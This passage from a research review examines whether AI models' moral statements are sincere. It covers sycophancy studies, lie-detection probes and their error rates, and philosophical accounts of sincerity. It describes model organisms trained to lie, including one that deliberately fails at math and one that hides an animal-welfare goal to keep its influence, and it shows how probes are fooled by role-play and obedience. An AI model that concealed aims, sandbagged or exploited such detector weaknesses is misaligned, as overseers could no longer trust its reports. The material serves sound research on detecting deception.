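| Gemma 3 12B | Factual | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| Gemma 3 12B | Opinion | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Factual | 0.91 | 0.61 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Opinion | 0.70 | 0.92 |

Factual and moral sycophancy look similar in Gemma and more distinct in Llama. Their steering directions show the same pattern, with a cosine between them of 0.84 in Gemma and −0.11 in Llama. A detector that works on factual sycophancy may therefore catch the moral kind in one model and miss it in another.

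We can't tell from these results whether the models were insincere. The researchers read the hidden states after the reply was complete, so the probes may have picked up on the reply's agreeable wording. The earlier neutral reply also came from a different model, so abandoning that position didn't mean abandoning a view the tested model had reached itself.

The case that models change their minds is strongest for factual questions. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, attached wrong answers to factual questions and varied who endorsed them. Four frontier models followed apparently reliable sources more often than they followed the user. They followed the user about equally often whether they expected the user or only a private grader to see their answer, which is hard to explain if they were trying to please the user.

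When researchers removed 1,000 weights that supported sycophancy in two smaller models, the models also became less responsive to reliable sources. The researchers suggest that sycophancy comes from treating the user's claim as stronger evidence than it is. But they found no consistent sign that the same mechanism supports excessive validation of a user's moral views.

Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, followed a user's wrong answer through Llama-3.1-8B. The user's answer began to influence the last token of the prompt around layer 12, before the model began selecting its own answer at layer 17. The attention heads that normally retrieve the correct answer then retrieved the user's answer. This looks more like a biased judgment than a correct one overridden at the last moment. It might help explain why truth probes do so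 poorly on sycophantic lies, since some of these answers may not be lies. But when the user asked only "Are you sure?", different heads suppressed the model's original answer.

In *Beyond Sycophancy*, Wang and Koch (2026) tested eight models on 78 ethical dilemmas. In one experiment, they showed the model a position it had not favored and presented it as an earlier answer by the model itself, the user or another AI. GPT-4o switched to that position 91 percent of the time when it was attributed to GPT-4o, 44 percent when attributed to the user and 17 percent when attributed to another AI. A wish to please the user can't explain why the model's supposed earlier answer had the largest effect. The effect was much weaker in newer models. Wang and Koch also found that most models resisted views far from their own, and they note that a view's being close to the model's own, or attributed to the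 model, is not evidence that it is right.

A model that changes its verdict for a poor reason may still be sincere, just as people who are easily persuaded can sincerely hold whatever view they heard last. Its sincerity depends on whether its evaluation changed along with its answer, which Wang and Koch's results can't show because they measured only output probabilities.

Pradhan and colleagues looked inside the models by training probes to detect whether the user's lean matched the side the model had picked earlier. On policy questions, Ministral 14B followed users almost completely, although they had only stated a lean and not argued for it. The probe still identified the model's own side with 88 percent accuracy, compared with a baseline of 53 percent. This is good evidence that Ministral's replies changed without a matching change inside the model. It is weaker evidence of insincerity,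 because the users had asked for help thinking and the model's "own side" was a forced choice that the researchers decline to call a belief.

### Tests that tell the causes apart

**Rephrasing the question** can help locate the cause of a disagreement. If the probe's reading flips when the wording changes but the verdict doesn't, the error is probably in the probe. If both vary, the model may be undecided. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, made small edits to 2,939 Reddit dilemmas and found that 7.5 percent of verdicts flipped, about the rate expected from asking the same question again. Retelling the story from another point of view flipped 24.3 percent, and flips were most common in ambiguous cases. In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026), newer models kept their verdict on 9 or 10 of 10 paraphrased pairs.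 A stable verdict can still be sycophantic. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) reports that a model trained to argue its moral answers more decisively sided with the narrator from both perspectives 44.0 percent of the time, compared with 45.3 percent before the training.

The researcher can present the act neutrally, then with the user's opinion, and then with the same opinion attributed to a stranger. If only the user's opinion changes the verdict and the probe's reading stays the same, the model is probably withholding something. If the stranger's opinion also changes the verdict and the reading changes too, the model more likely changed its mind. The researcher should ask for the verdict in the same words each time, to avoid the ambiguity in Li and colleagues' comparison.

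A mismatch that appears at only one of many layers may be an accident of which layer the researcher chose, so it helps to check others. Very early layers can also miss the relevant distinction. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2025) compared agreement with true claims and agreement with false ones, using only questions the model could answer correctly. In Qwen3-30B, the directions for the two were almost identical in early layers (cosine 0.99) and nearly perpendicular by layer 25 (0.07). The researchers could also steer each kind separately. A similar test on a moral question would have to use the model's own neutral verdict in place of the true answer. A reading that moves from "wrong" to "acceptable" before the model answers would point to a changed evaluation, while one that stays at "wrong" would fit withheld disapproval.

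**Changing the reading tests whether the answer depends on it.** Pradhan and colleagues pushed each model's hidden states against the model's own side. Qwen3.8-27B's replies went from an average of 1.29 in favor of that side to 1.76 against it. Ministral's also reversed, but Muse's barely moved. A random push of the same size did not have this effect. At full strength, the push garbled about half of Ministral's replies, but a push half as strong had a similar effect and left 96 percent of them usable.

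Deleting the direction left the replies unchanged, perhaps because the model stores the same information elsewhere. Pushing along the direction also had little effect when the user had asked for a one-sided argument, although the probe could still read the model's side. So if a push doesn't change the answer when the user has stated an opinion, the researcher should try the same push on a neutral question. If it changes only the answer to the neutral question, something other than the evaluation is controlling the answer when the user's opinion is present. This could be a tendency to please the user or the task the user set.

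## How reliable are the borrowed lie detectors?

Researchers can interpret a mismatch only if they know how often the detector errs. Most evidence on error rates comes from lies about facts and about a model's own hidden habits, because researchers have some way to tell which statements on these topics are lies. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) reports one of the broadest tests so far, run at the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body.

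How reliable a detector must be depends on its use. Cooney and colleagues distinguish a weak hope from a strong one. Under the weak hope, the detector is one of several auditing tools. It can be useful even if it responds to general misbehavior instead of lying, because auditors would use other means to check whatever it flags. Under the strong hope, the detector would support confident claims about what a model believes, whether or not the model is honest. For example, researchers could claim there is less than a 5 percent chance that a model believes it has a goal of escaping its developer's control. To find out whether a model sincerely condemns cheating, researchers need a detector that comes close to fulfilling the strong hope, because they could not infer how the model judges cheating from a sign of general misbehavior.

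### Models told to lie

For the first test, the researchers took trivia questions that a model answered correctly when asked neutrally. They then asked the same questions with a system prompt (standing instructions that come before the conversation) that encouraged either honesty or lying. They wrote 64 prompts of each kind, and the lying ones used direct orders, pressure and role-play. Half of the lying prompts also told the model to keep up the lie if challenged.

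They compared four detectors:

| Detector | What it reads | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning judge | The model's written reasoning and its answer | GPT-5.5 Pro rates from 0 to 10 how likely a lie is, and 8 or more counts as a lie |
| Apollo probe | Hidden states during the answer | A classifier learns the difference between instructions to be honest and instructions to deceive |
| Did-You-Lie probe | The hidden state at the "yes" or "no" that follows the question "did you lie?" | A classifier learns from models told to be honest, to lie and confess, or to lie and deny it |
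| Unrelated-questions classifier | The probabilities of "yes" and "no" on 50 follow-up questions unrelated to the lie | A classifier learns how these probabilities shift after a lie |

The researchers trained the last three detectors separately for each model. They set the cutoffs so that each detector flagged 1 percent of answers to a standard set of everyday requests.

Across 31 open models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters, all four detectors tended to work better on more capable models (rank correlations of 0.41 to 0.71). The three trained detectors had median balanced accuracies of 0.81 to 0.85. Balanced accuracy is the average of a detector's success rates on lies and on honest statements, so guessing gives 0.5. Even on GLM 5.1, one of the most capable models tested, the best of the three reached only 0.91, which the researchers consider too low for the strong hope.

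### Models trained to lie

A model told to lie has the instruction in its context, and a detector may respond to the instruction rather than the lie. Auditors worry more about a model that lies because of its training. To imitate such a model, researchers build model organisms, which are models trained to have a known flaw.

Many existing model organisms may not be lying. A model trained to claim that the sky is green might have come to believe it, or might produce the sentence automatically. Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of model organisms and found limited evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposed to be hiding.

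The researchers therefore built 13 new model organisms from two Qwen models with 27 billion parameters, using seven hidden behaviors. For each behavior, they wrote a system prompt describing it, collected the model's reasoning and answers to about 2,000 questions, and had another model lightly edit them. They then trained the model on the results without the system prompt. One organism believes that the user is a woman. When asked to translate "I went to the bakery" into French, it reasons that the user is female and uses the feminine verb form. When asked whether it knows the user's gender, it reasons that it does but answers that it doesn't.

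The researchers discarded transcripts in which the written reasoning showed no clear sign of the belief. But they had also trained the model organisms on such reasoning, so it could also have been a reflex. They therefore tested some organisms on new tasks where the belief mattered only indirectly. The organisms with a secret about the user's gender acted on it in 60 percent of cases on the older Qwen model and 78 percent on the newer one. The organisms that deliberately fail at math reasoned about doing so on 94 percent of new math questions.

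On these trained lies, the three detectors that do not read the reasoning lost most of their accuracy:

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated-questions classifier | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

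The judge scored 0.82 on the trained lies, partly because the researchers had kept only lies where the model's belief was visible in its reasoning, which is what the judge checks for. The judge also depends on the model reasoning in writing. On prompted lies, it scored 0.95 and 0.97 for the two Qwen models but 0.53 for Llama 3.3 70B, which does not write out its reasoning before it answers.

The AUROC figures show that the probes kept some information. The Apollo probe still ranked lies above honest statements most of the time, which means much of its failure comes from a cutoff that no longer separates the two well. As with truth probes, resetting the cutoff for moral statements would require labeled moral examples.

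To test whether training had caused the detectors' low scores, Cooney and colleagues gave the system prompts for the gender secret to a Qwen model without that training. The Apollo probe and the unrelated-questions classifier still scored near chance, so they evidently cannot detect this kind of lie. The Did-You-Lie probe scored 0.85, which suggests that training caused its lower score on the trained model. If training has the same effect on lies about ethics, a probe that passes every test on models told to misstate their moral views could still miss a model that learned to do so in training.

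### The organism with a hidden concern for animals

One of the seven behaviors comes close to a concealed moral commitment. The organism learned to treat reducing animal suffering as a core objective, and to hide this so that users would keep using it and it would keep its influence. It offers another dish when asked for a foie gras recipe, and steers users toward wildlife photography when they ask for tips on trophy hunting. If a user asks whether it cares more about animals than about helping, it reasons that it does, then tells the user it doesn't.

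Cooney and colleagues pooled the detector results for hidden moral aims with those for three less morally charged behaviors, such as inventing citations. They did check how often ordinary models falsely confess to having such an aim. Llama 3.3 70B did so on eight of 40 questions, while one of the two Qwen models did so once and the other never did. A confession from Llama would therefore be poor evidence of a hidden moral aim.

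The evidence that this organism holds its belief is also weaker than for the gender and math organisms, because the tests on new tasks did not include it. Its lies are about its own behavior, such as "I have no special rules about animals". Catching such a lie does not show that a detector could catch an insincere moral claim such as "there is nothing wrong with foie gras". The researchers could test this by asking the organism for moral verdicts on foie gras and hunting, both when it has a reason to hide its concern and when it does not.

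### Better results with more training data

Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues at FAR.AI got much better results on the same seven behaviors in *Telling FIBS* (2026). They trained probes on about 153,000 transcripts from 28 sources, labeled by whether the model stated something it had reason to believe false. The probes read six layers instead of one, and the more complex ones also combined many tokens. After each of the organism's denials, they added the question "Did you respond truthfully?" and compared the probe's scores for the replies "Yes" and "No".

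They tested the newer Qwen versions of the seven organisms and one of their own, and hid the written reasoning from the probes. The AUROC was between 0.904 and 0.997 for five of the eight, including the animal-welfare organism. It was 0.81 and 0.83 for the two gender secrets and 0.63 for the math organism. The math organism's AUROC rose to 0.93 when the context included an example of the model deliberately failing, so the model may not have represented itself as having that habit without a reminder.

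This is the best evidence so far that a probe can catch a model hiding a moral aim. Some of the improvement over the earlier test may come from clearer examples, because Hollinsworth and colleagues used a judge to read the reasoning and kept only the lies it flagged and the honest denials it didn't flag.

The probes also had little advantage over the model's own output probabilities. The researchers computed how much more probability the model gave to the reply admitting a lie than to the reply denying it. Across the eight organisms, this margin had a median AUROC of 0.913, compared with 0.908 for the most complex probe. As with the small Qwen model that always answered "YES", the output probabilities contained information that was missing from the model's answers.

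Another of their tests resembles pressure from a user. They chose multiple-choice questions that a model answered the same way ten times out of ten, then added a hint that led it to switch. The probes had to detect whether the model would be lying if it claimed that it would have given the same answer without the hint. On all but the smallest Qwen model, the best probe was almost perfect, and so were the output probabilities. That is far better than the 0.55 that Ying and colleagues' truth probes scored on sycophantic lies. But the follow-up question is about the hint's influence, so it could also catch a model that had sincerely changed its mind.

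The organism that the FAR.AI team built itself shows that a lie can depend on the role a model is playing. When the system prompt says the user is a business customer, the model promotes a fictional company called Bird Labs and denies doing so. The probes caught 94 percent of these denials, with a false-alarm rate of 2 percent. When the system prompt says the user has a free account, the model behaves normally, and the probes flagged only 2 percent of its denials. The researchers suggest that in this role the model may "believe" it has no such goal. An auditor who asks about a moral aim while the model is in the wrong role could get a denial that is sincere for that role, even though the aim still guides the model in other roles.

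### Finding lies to test on

To measure a detector's accuracy, researchers need statements they already know to be lies. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) argues that the field lacks such examples, because labeling a statement a lie requires a claim about what the model believes. Establishing that belief is itself a form of lie detection, so the test is circular. Researchers can only use lies that another method has already exposed, and a detector that does well on those may still fail on lies that no other method can expose.

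A falsehood labelled as a lie may not be one. It may be a trained reflex, much as a dog may whine at the door because it has learned that whining gets it into the garden, not because it wants its owner to think it needs to go out. It can also be role-play. When Gemini 2.5 Pro was told that it was a secret agent hiding a security breach from the president, it answered with stage directions about its posture and steady voice, as if writing fiction. In other cases, the prompt seems to change what the model believes. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model, they found it very hard to convince it otherwise.

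Smith and colleagues consider several ways around the problem and find none sufficient. Written reasoning can show that a model is deceiving someone. But if researchers take all their labels from it, they will mark a model as honest whenever it deceives without writing that down, and they can't tell whether a detector is picking up deception or only deceptive talk. Researchers can also train a belief into a model, but then they have to check whether the training worked. Smith and colleagues are more hopeful about models that act in complex environments, where an action can contradict what the model says.

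This circularity is harder to avoid for moral beliefs, because they have no answer key and show up in fewer other tasks. Factual beliefs affect unrelated tasks, as the belief about the user's gender affected French grammar. A belief that copying in an exam is wrong mainly affects choices and other moral verdicts, and those verdicts may be just as rehearsed.

Choices are weak evidence too. Smith and colleagues point out that we can usually infer a belief from an action only if we know what the agent wants. We can reasonably guess that animals want food and safety, but nobody knows what a language model wants, if anything. Moral beliefs are even harder to infer, because people often do what they believe is wrong. A student who copies may still think copying is wrong, and one who doesn't copy may only be afraid of getting caught. Similarly, the animal-welfare organism's refusal to give a foie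 gras recipe could come from a conviction about suffering or a rule about recipes.

Hollinsworth and colleagues accept three kinds of evidence that a model holds a belief, and each is weaker in ethics. The first is that the conversation has already established the fact, but a conversation can rarely establish that an act is wrong. The second is that the model gave a different answer when it had no incentive to lie, but training on approved moral answers could create an incentive that is always present. The third is that training required the model to absorb the belief, but researchers still need to show that it absorbed a moral view rather than a way of talking.

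### Role-play and obedience

Detectors can also fail by learning to recognize something that usually accompanies honesty rather than honesty itself. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) had three models play 15 characters with false beliefs, including a flat-earther, a medieval physician and a loyal Party member from Orwell's *1984*. They collected 8,916 answers, half in character and half as an ordinary assistant.

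The researchers tested eight existing probes on these answers, and most separated the true from the false fairly well. But only the false answers came with a prompt describing a character, so a probe could succeed by detecting the prompt. When the researchers put the same character prompt before both answers, several probes dropped below chance.

They also tested whether the probes confuse truth with obedience. In one example, the model must say what 7 + 6 is and put the answer in square brackets. One reply is "(13)", which is correct but breaks the formatting instruction, and the other is "[11]", which is wrong but follows it. These are the AUROC results for some of the probes on Llama 3.3 70B:

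| Probe | Character prompt on false answers only | Same character prompt on both | Obedience test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did-You-Lie | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| Apollo | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Trained on 129,776 honest and dishonest replies | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| Trained on simple facts in chat format | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| New probe | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

An AUROC near zero means the probe almost always rated the obedient falsehood as more truthful than the disobedient truth. This strengthens the earlier worry that a probe may score a trained condemnation of cheating as true whether or not the model holds that view. A probe that tracks obedience would make the same mistake about a model that reassures a cheating student because the system prompt tells it to be supportive.

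von Klinski and colleagues trained the new probe on simple facts plus questions that the model had been told to answer incorrectly, so that obedience no longer went with truth. Its perfect score on the obedience test is therefore partly built in. The character results are more informative, since its training included no such characters. But other confusions probably remain. On Gemma 4, the Did-You-Lie probe passed the obedience test and two similar ones almost perfectly, yet scored 0.171 when both answers followed the character prompt.

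Whether the character results count as failures depends on whether a probe should track the assistant's beliefs or the character's. The researchers define a lie as a statement that contradicts what the model consistently answers as a helpful assistant with no incentive to lie. A probe that follows the flat-earther's beliefs is wrong by that standard, though it might be tracking what the model represents as true in that role. The definition works for the shape of the Earth, but applying it to ethics would assume that the assistant's usual moral verdicts are sincere, which is what needs to be checked.

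### One detector or several?

The results may be mixed partly because there are many kinds of lies. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained 2,000 probes like the Apollo probe on Gemma 2 9B, a small and now old model. They varied the instructions to be honest or dishonest, the facts in the training statements, the layer and the choice of tokens. The instructions accounted for 70.6 percent of the variation in the probes' performance and the facts for only 2.5 percent.

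The researchers then wrote instructions for 16 types of deception, such as evasion, concealment and lying under pressure. Over ten test sets, the standard probe had an average AUROC of 0.689. The best single replacement reached 0.721, and picking the best specialized probe for each test set raised the average to 0.797. They made these picks after seeing the results, so 0.797 is a ceiling that an auditor could not expect to reach. When they generated new examples of each type, the matching probe beat the standard one for 12 of the 16 types.

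For moral verdicts, this suggests training a probe on the contrast between an instruction to give an honest judgment and an instruction to give the judgment the listener wants to hear. The closest existing probe is the one for lying under pressure. On a test set where models had an incentive to deny known facts, it raised the AUROC from 0.374 to 0.697, a large gain that still leaves it a weak detector. A specialized moral probe would also have to be tested on verdicts known to be insincere, so the circularity would remain.

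### How many alarms would be real?

The invented example of 1,000 moral questions showed how a probe's errors can outnumber the insincere verdicts when those are few. Published error rates allow a more realistic estimate. The Apollo probe's developers reported in 2025 that it caught at least 96 percent of deceptive answers with a false-alarm rate of 1 percent. Cooney and colleagues found that the published code set the cutoff using the scores of individual tokens from all the calibration answers, when it should have averaged the scores within each answer first. Correcting this lowered detection on the role-play test set from 96 to 73.2 percent.

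Suppose that a model makes 10,000 moral statements, that 1 percent of them are insincere (an invented figure, since nobody knows the real one), and that the corrected rates hold:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insincere | 73 | 27 | 100 |
| Sincere | 99 | 9,801 | 9,900 |
| Total | 172 | 9,828 | 10,000 |

Only about 73 of the 172 alarms, or 42 percent, are real. In general, the share of real alarms is

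share = π*d* / (π*d* + (1 − π)*f*),

where π is the proportion of insincere statements, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate. Restoring the original 96 percent detection rate would raise the share only to 49 percent. Cutting false alarms to 0.1 percent would raise it to 88 percent.

The 1 percent false-alarm rate is probably too low for moral statements, because it comes from answers to everyday requests. Natarajan and colleagues found that the standard probe often flagged harmless fiction. It also flagged a truthful answer about Boeing's safety problems from a model that had been told to protect the company's reputation. If 5 percent of sincere moral statements set off the detector, only 73 of 568 alarms would be correct.

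The original numbers would still be useful for the weak hope. Auditors could examine 172 statements instead of 10,000 and find nearly three quarters of the insincere ones, provided they had some other way to check each alarm. The strong hope requires much more. Suppose an auditor starts out thinking that a moral statement is equally likely to be sincere or insincere. If the detector raises no alarm, the chance of insincerity falls only to 21 percent. It would fall only to 41 percent with a detector that catches 31 percent of lies, as the Did-You-Lie probe would on trained lies if its false-alarm rate stayed at 1 percent.

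## If words and internal reading agree, is the model sincere?

Suppose a model says that copying in an exam is wrong, and a well-tested probe gives the same result. This agreement is evidence that the model is sincere only if the probe reads the kind of state that sincerity requires and an insincere model would probably have produced a different reading.

### What a sincere moral statement expresses

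So far, sincerity has meant having the state of mind that one's statement purports to express. According to *Straight talk* (Eriksson, 2009), this is the most common definition among philosophers. For example, a promise expresses an intention, and thanks express gratitude. Philosophers disagree about which state of mind moral statements express.

On the belief account, "copying is wrong" expresses the belief that copying is wrong. Expressivists disagree. They treat a class of claims as expressing an attitude instead of describing or reporting a fact, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethical Expressivism* explains. For "copying is wrong", the attitude might be disapproval of copying. Expressivists can still talk about moral beliefs, and Hengst's *Expressing Moral Belief* (2022) sets out to explain how people can have and act on such beliefs if expressivism is right.

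The British philosopher R. M. Hare tied moral statements more closely to action. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Richard Mervyn Hare*, he argued in *The Language of Morals* (1952) that "a person ought to do X" entails the command "let that person do X". For Hare, sincerely agreeing with the statement means having an overriding desire that the person do X. If the statement is about oneself and the action seems feasible, it means intending to do X.

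The obvious objection is that people often admit they ought to do something and then don't do it. Hare first replied that such people may be psychologically unable to act, or may be using "ought" in a weakened sense. He later accepted that different things go wrong in different cases. An expressivist who requires only a wish or an aspiration avoids the problem.

Eriksson also discusses cases in which speakers are wrong about themselves. Michael believes he likes cherries and says so, but he doesn't like them. Sara believes she dislikes vanilla ice cream but claims to like it so that she can get into a factory and sabotage the place. Without knowing it, she does like vanilla ice cream. On the common view, Sara is sincere and Michael isn't, which many people would find backward. The philosopher Michael Ridge therefore proposed that speakers are sincere if they believe they have the state of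 mind that they believe their words express.

| Account | What a sincere "copying is wrong" requires | What would be evidence in a model |
|---|---|---|
| Belief | The belief that copying is wrong | The model represents the sentence as true and relies on it |
| Expressivism | An attitude such as disapproval of copying | A negative evaluation of copying influences its answers and choices |
| Hare | An overriding desire that people not copy, and an intention not to copy oneself | The model does not cheat or help others cheat |
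| Ridge | The belief that one has the state of mind one takes the words to express | The model represents itself as holding this view |

A probe trained on true and false statements tests at most the belief account. A probe for approval of acts comes closer to testing for an attitude, if the approval influences what the model does. Neither tests Ridge's account, because neither reads how the model represents its own views. A question like "Did you respond truthfully?", which Hollinsworth and colleagues added after a model's denials, comes closer to testing that account. In an abstract on PhilArchive's *Citations of* page for Ridge's paper, Elmar Unnsteinsson argues that unconscious states, as well as what speakers believe about themselves, can determine whether a statement is sincere. If he is right, a probe could be relevant even when a model has no accurate view of itself.

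Eriksson concludes that people use the word "sincere" for several different things, and that there may be no fact about which use is correct. Researchers who call a model sincere should therefore say which use they mean.

Some moral answers may be neither sincere nor insincere. Eriksson borrows Richard Moran's example of a student in an oral exam who gives the causes of the American Civil War as the lectures presented them. The student may doubt that account, but both student and teacher know the exam tests what the lectures taught, so Moran sees no reason to think the student is trying to mislead the teacher. A model that has learned to give approved moral answers may be in a similar position. The comparison is imperfect because a user who asks for moral advice usually takes the answer as advice rather than recitation.

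### Does the model have beliefs that a probe could read?

The belief account applies only if models have beliefs. Emily Bender and colleagues described language models as "stochastic parrots" that combine word sequences without reference to meaning. Murray Shanahan argued that a bare model doesn't really know anything, because all it does is predict sequences. Levinstein and Herrmann reply that these arguments confuse a system's goal with its means of reaching that goal. An investor may care only about profit, but still needs beliefs about companies to make one. Similarly, a model trained only to predict words might predict them better if it keeps track of which claims are true. Levinstein and Herrmann consider whether models have beliefs a largely empirical question, because tracking the truth is useful for some tasks and not for others.

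We find this reply convincing for facts but weaker for ethics. A model that tracks where cities are can predict many sentences about cities. To predict what people write about cheating, it needs to track who condemns cheating and when, and its own view about who is right would add little. So we have reason to expect a model trained on prediction to represent other people's moral opinions, but much less reason to expect it to have moral beliefs of its own. Later training might create such beliefs, for example if applying one standard consistently helps the model judge new cases.

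Even if a model has beliefs, a probe may read something else. Levinstein and Herrmann imagine someone who forecasts stock prices by asking an uncle who is always wrong and then predicting the opposite. The forecasts are accurate and depend entirely on the uncle's advice, but the uncle doesn't believe them or use them when he buys stocks. Training likewise rewards a probe for being accurate, whether or not the model uses the information the probe extracts.

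They draw on three conditions from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding for when a pattern of activity represents a property. The pattern must carry information about the property, the system must use the pattern for its task, and the pattern must be able to misrepresent the property. The forecasts in the example carry information about stock prices, but the uncle doesn't use them.

Levinstein and Herrmann also list properties that a probe could track instead of truth because they coincide with it in the training data. One is "true and socially acceptable to assert". This is a particular problem for ethics, because the readings of a probe that partly tracks social acceptability would tend to match a model's moral statements even when those statements are lip service.

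Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four requirements for a representation to count as belief-like. A representation can meet each of them to a greater or lesser degree:

- **Accuracy:** it is mostly right on questions where the model should know the answer.
- **Coherence:** it respects logic and stays the same when a rewording keeps the meaning.
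- **Uniformity:** researchers can decode it in the same way across different subjects.
- **Use:** the model relies on it when producing its output.

Accuracy is the hardest to test in ethics. Herrmann and Levinstein exclude contested claims such as "humans have free will" from accuracy tests, even though people would like to know what models "think" about them. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) relied instead on coherence and consistency to measure models' positions on subjective questions. Coherence is a weak substitute, since many incompatible moral outlooks are coherent. It may be better to establish accuracy on facts and then show that the same representation extends to moral statements. Ying and colleagues' results give this some support, but only for verdicts that almost everyone accepts.

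Researchers can test whether a model uses a representation by changing it and checking whether the model's answers change. In one of Herrmann and Levinstein's examples, someone leaving the house in the rain asks whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. If researchers push the model's representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" toward false and the model then recommends the newspaper, it was probably using that representation. A moral version could push "copying in an exam is wrong" toward false and then ask for advice on running a fair exam. A change in the advice would show that the model uses the representation, but not that its original verdict was honest, because a liar also uses accurate beliefs to deceive.

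In 2024 Herrmann and Levinstein doubted that behavior alone could reveal stable beliefs in models. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, provide evidence that it can, at least for some factual questions. They gave models 500 cases in each of three areas: screening patients for kidney disease, finding the werewolf in a social deduction game, and predicting the results of social science experiments. For each case they asked 16 questions that depended on the same unknown fact, some requesting a probability and others a decision or a bet.

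The researchers then used some of the answers to infer a single number *z* between 0 and 1, interpreted as the model's degree of belief, and used *z* to predict the other answers. For a yes-or-no decision, they assumed

logit P(yes) = α + β · logit(*z*), with logit(*p*) = log(*p* / (1 − *p*)),

where α and β are constants fitted to each kind of question. For the most capable models, the predictions ranked pairs of answers correctly about 80 to 95 percent of the time. Adding a second number brought no detectable improvement. Weaker models were much less predictable, which fits the finding in *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) that larger models pass consistency checks on their beliefs more often.

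These results make it reasonable to speak of beliefs when predicting what capable models will do, but they don't show whether a moral verdict expresses a belief. A model that consistently tracked the expected answer about cheating would also be predictable from a single number.

### When agreement is poor evidence

A probe at the last layer, or one trained on the model's own verdicts, may only be predicting the answer the model is about to give. If so, its agreement with that answer is little evidence that the model is sincere.

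Written reasoning creates another version of the problem. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, gave two open models a story about a trading system that has received an inside tip, and used their output probabilities to measure how strongly they preferred to conceal it. When the models reasoned first, about 87 percent of the reasoning texts stated the eventual answer before the measurement, so the measurement partly captured whether the models were consistent with what they had just written. Shkolnikov corrected for this by cutting each text before the first sentence that committed the model to an answer. Researchers who use a probe should also take its reading before that sentence.

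The question can also create the state that the probe reads. In another experiment, Shkolnikov told the models to choose one of ten numbered options secretly and reply only "DONE". At that point every run had the same text and therefore the same internal state, so no run could contain its own secret choice. When Shkolnikov later asked which option they had chosen, their answers were spread across all ten. When the text had specified a secret choice, the models assigned that option a probability of about 99.9 percent.

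Shkolnikov uses the term "deferred commitment" for the mistake of treating a later report as evidence that the choice, or the reason for it, already existed. Once sampling had picked an option, the models gave reasons that fitted it but had played no part in the choice.

Shkolnikov's criticism is about what models report later, but it also applies to probes that take their reading after a question. If a researcher asks "Is copying in an exam wrong?" and reads the hidden state at the end of the question, the evaluation may have formed only in response to the question. In that case, agreement between the answer and the reading shows at most that the answer matches a state that formed moments before.

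This doesn't make the answer insincere. People also form views when asked, and someone who has never considered whether it is wrong to read a stranger's messages over their shoulder can still answer sincerely. Moral verdicts can also be more stable than the secret choices were. If a model reaches the same verdict across many new conversations and wordings, it has a lasting tendency to judge the act that way.

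Deferred commitment is a bigger problem for claims about the past. If Anthropic's model said afterward that emptying the files was wrong, and a probe's reading matched that statement, this would not show that the model had judged it wrong at the time. Researchers would need a reading taken while the model was considering the act.

Training can also undermine the test. If a model learns to produce internal readings that satisfy the probe, its words and readings may agree regardless of how it evaluates right and wrong.

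Finally, a single agreement or mismatch may be an accident of sampling. Shkolnikov showed the models factual records and asked simple questions about them. Where the sampling settings allowed a false answer, about one sampled answer in five was false, even though the models usually gave the true answer a higher probability. This is another reason to use the model's answer probabilities instead of one sampled word.

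### How far should agreement change our minds?

Suppose that 10 percent of a model's moral statements are insincere, and that a detector is right 65 percent of the time about both sincere and insincere statements. The 10 percent is invented. The 65 percent matches the balanced accuracy of the Did-You-Lie probe on trained lies, although that probe's errors were not spread evenly between the two groups. For 1,000 statements, we would expect:

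| | Agreement | Mismatch | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insincere | 35 | 65 | 100 |
| Sincere | 585 | 315 | 900 |
| Total | 620 | 380 | 1,000 |

Of the 620 statements on which the words and the reading agree, 35 are insincere, or about 5.6 percent. In general,

P(insincere, given agreement) = π(1 − *a*) / [π(1 − *a*) + (1 − π)*a*],

where π is the share of insincere statements and *a* is the detector's accuracy. Agreement therefore lowers the chance of insincerity from 10 to 5.6 percent, which is a modest gain. A detector with 90 percent accuracy would lower it to 1.2 percent.

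Repeating the test helps only if the errors are independent. Four agreements with independent errors, at 65 percent accuracy, would bring the chance of insincerity just below 1 percent. But a probe that responds to social acceptability will probably make the same mistake on every rewording of the question, so a second agreement adds little. In the worst case, the probe only predicts the model's answer. If it agrees 95 percent of the time whether or not the model is sincere, agreement leaves the chance of insincerity at 10 percent.

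A model can sincerely hold a bad view, so even strong evidence of sincerity might not be reassuring. If a model says that copying is fine and its internal reading is also favorable, the two agree. Training on bad medical advice shifted both a model's statements about atrocities and its internal readings, so comparing the two could miss the change. A model might also sincerely condemn cheating but give more weight to finishing its task. Developers therefore have to judge separately whether the model's view is good and how much weight the model gives it.

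### Stability under challenge

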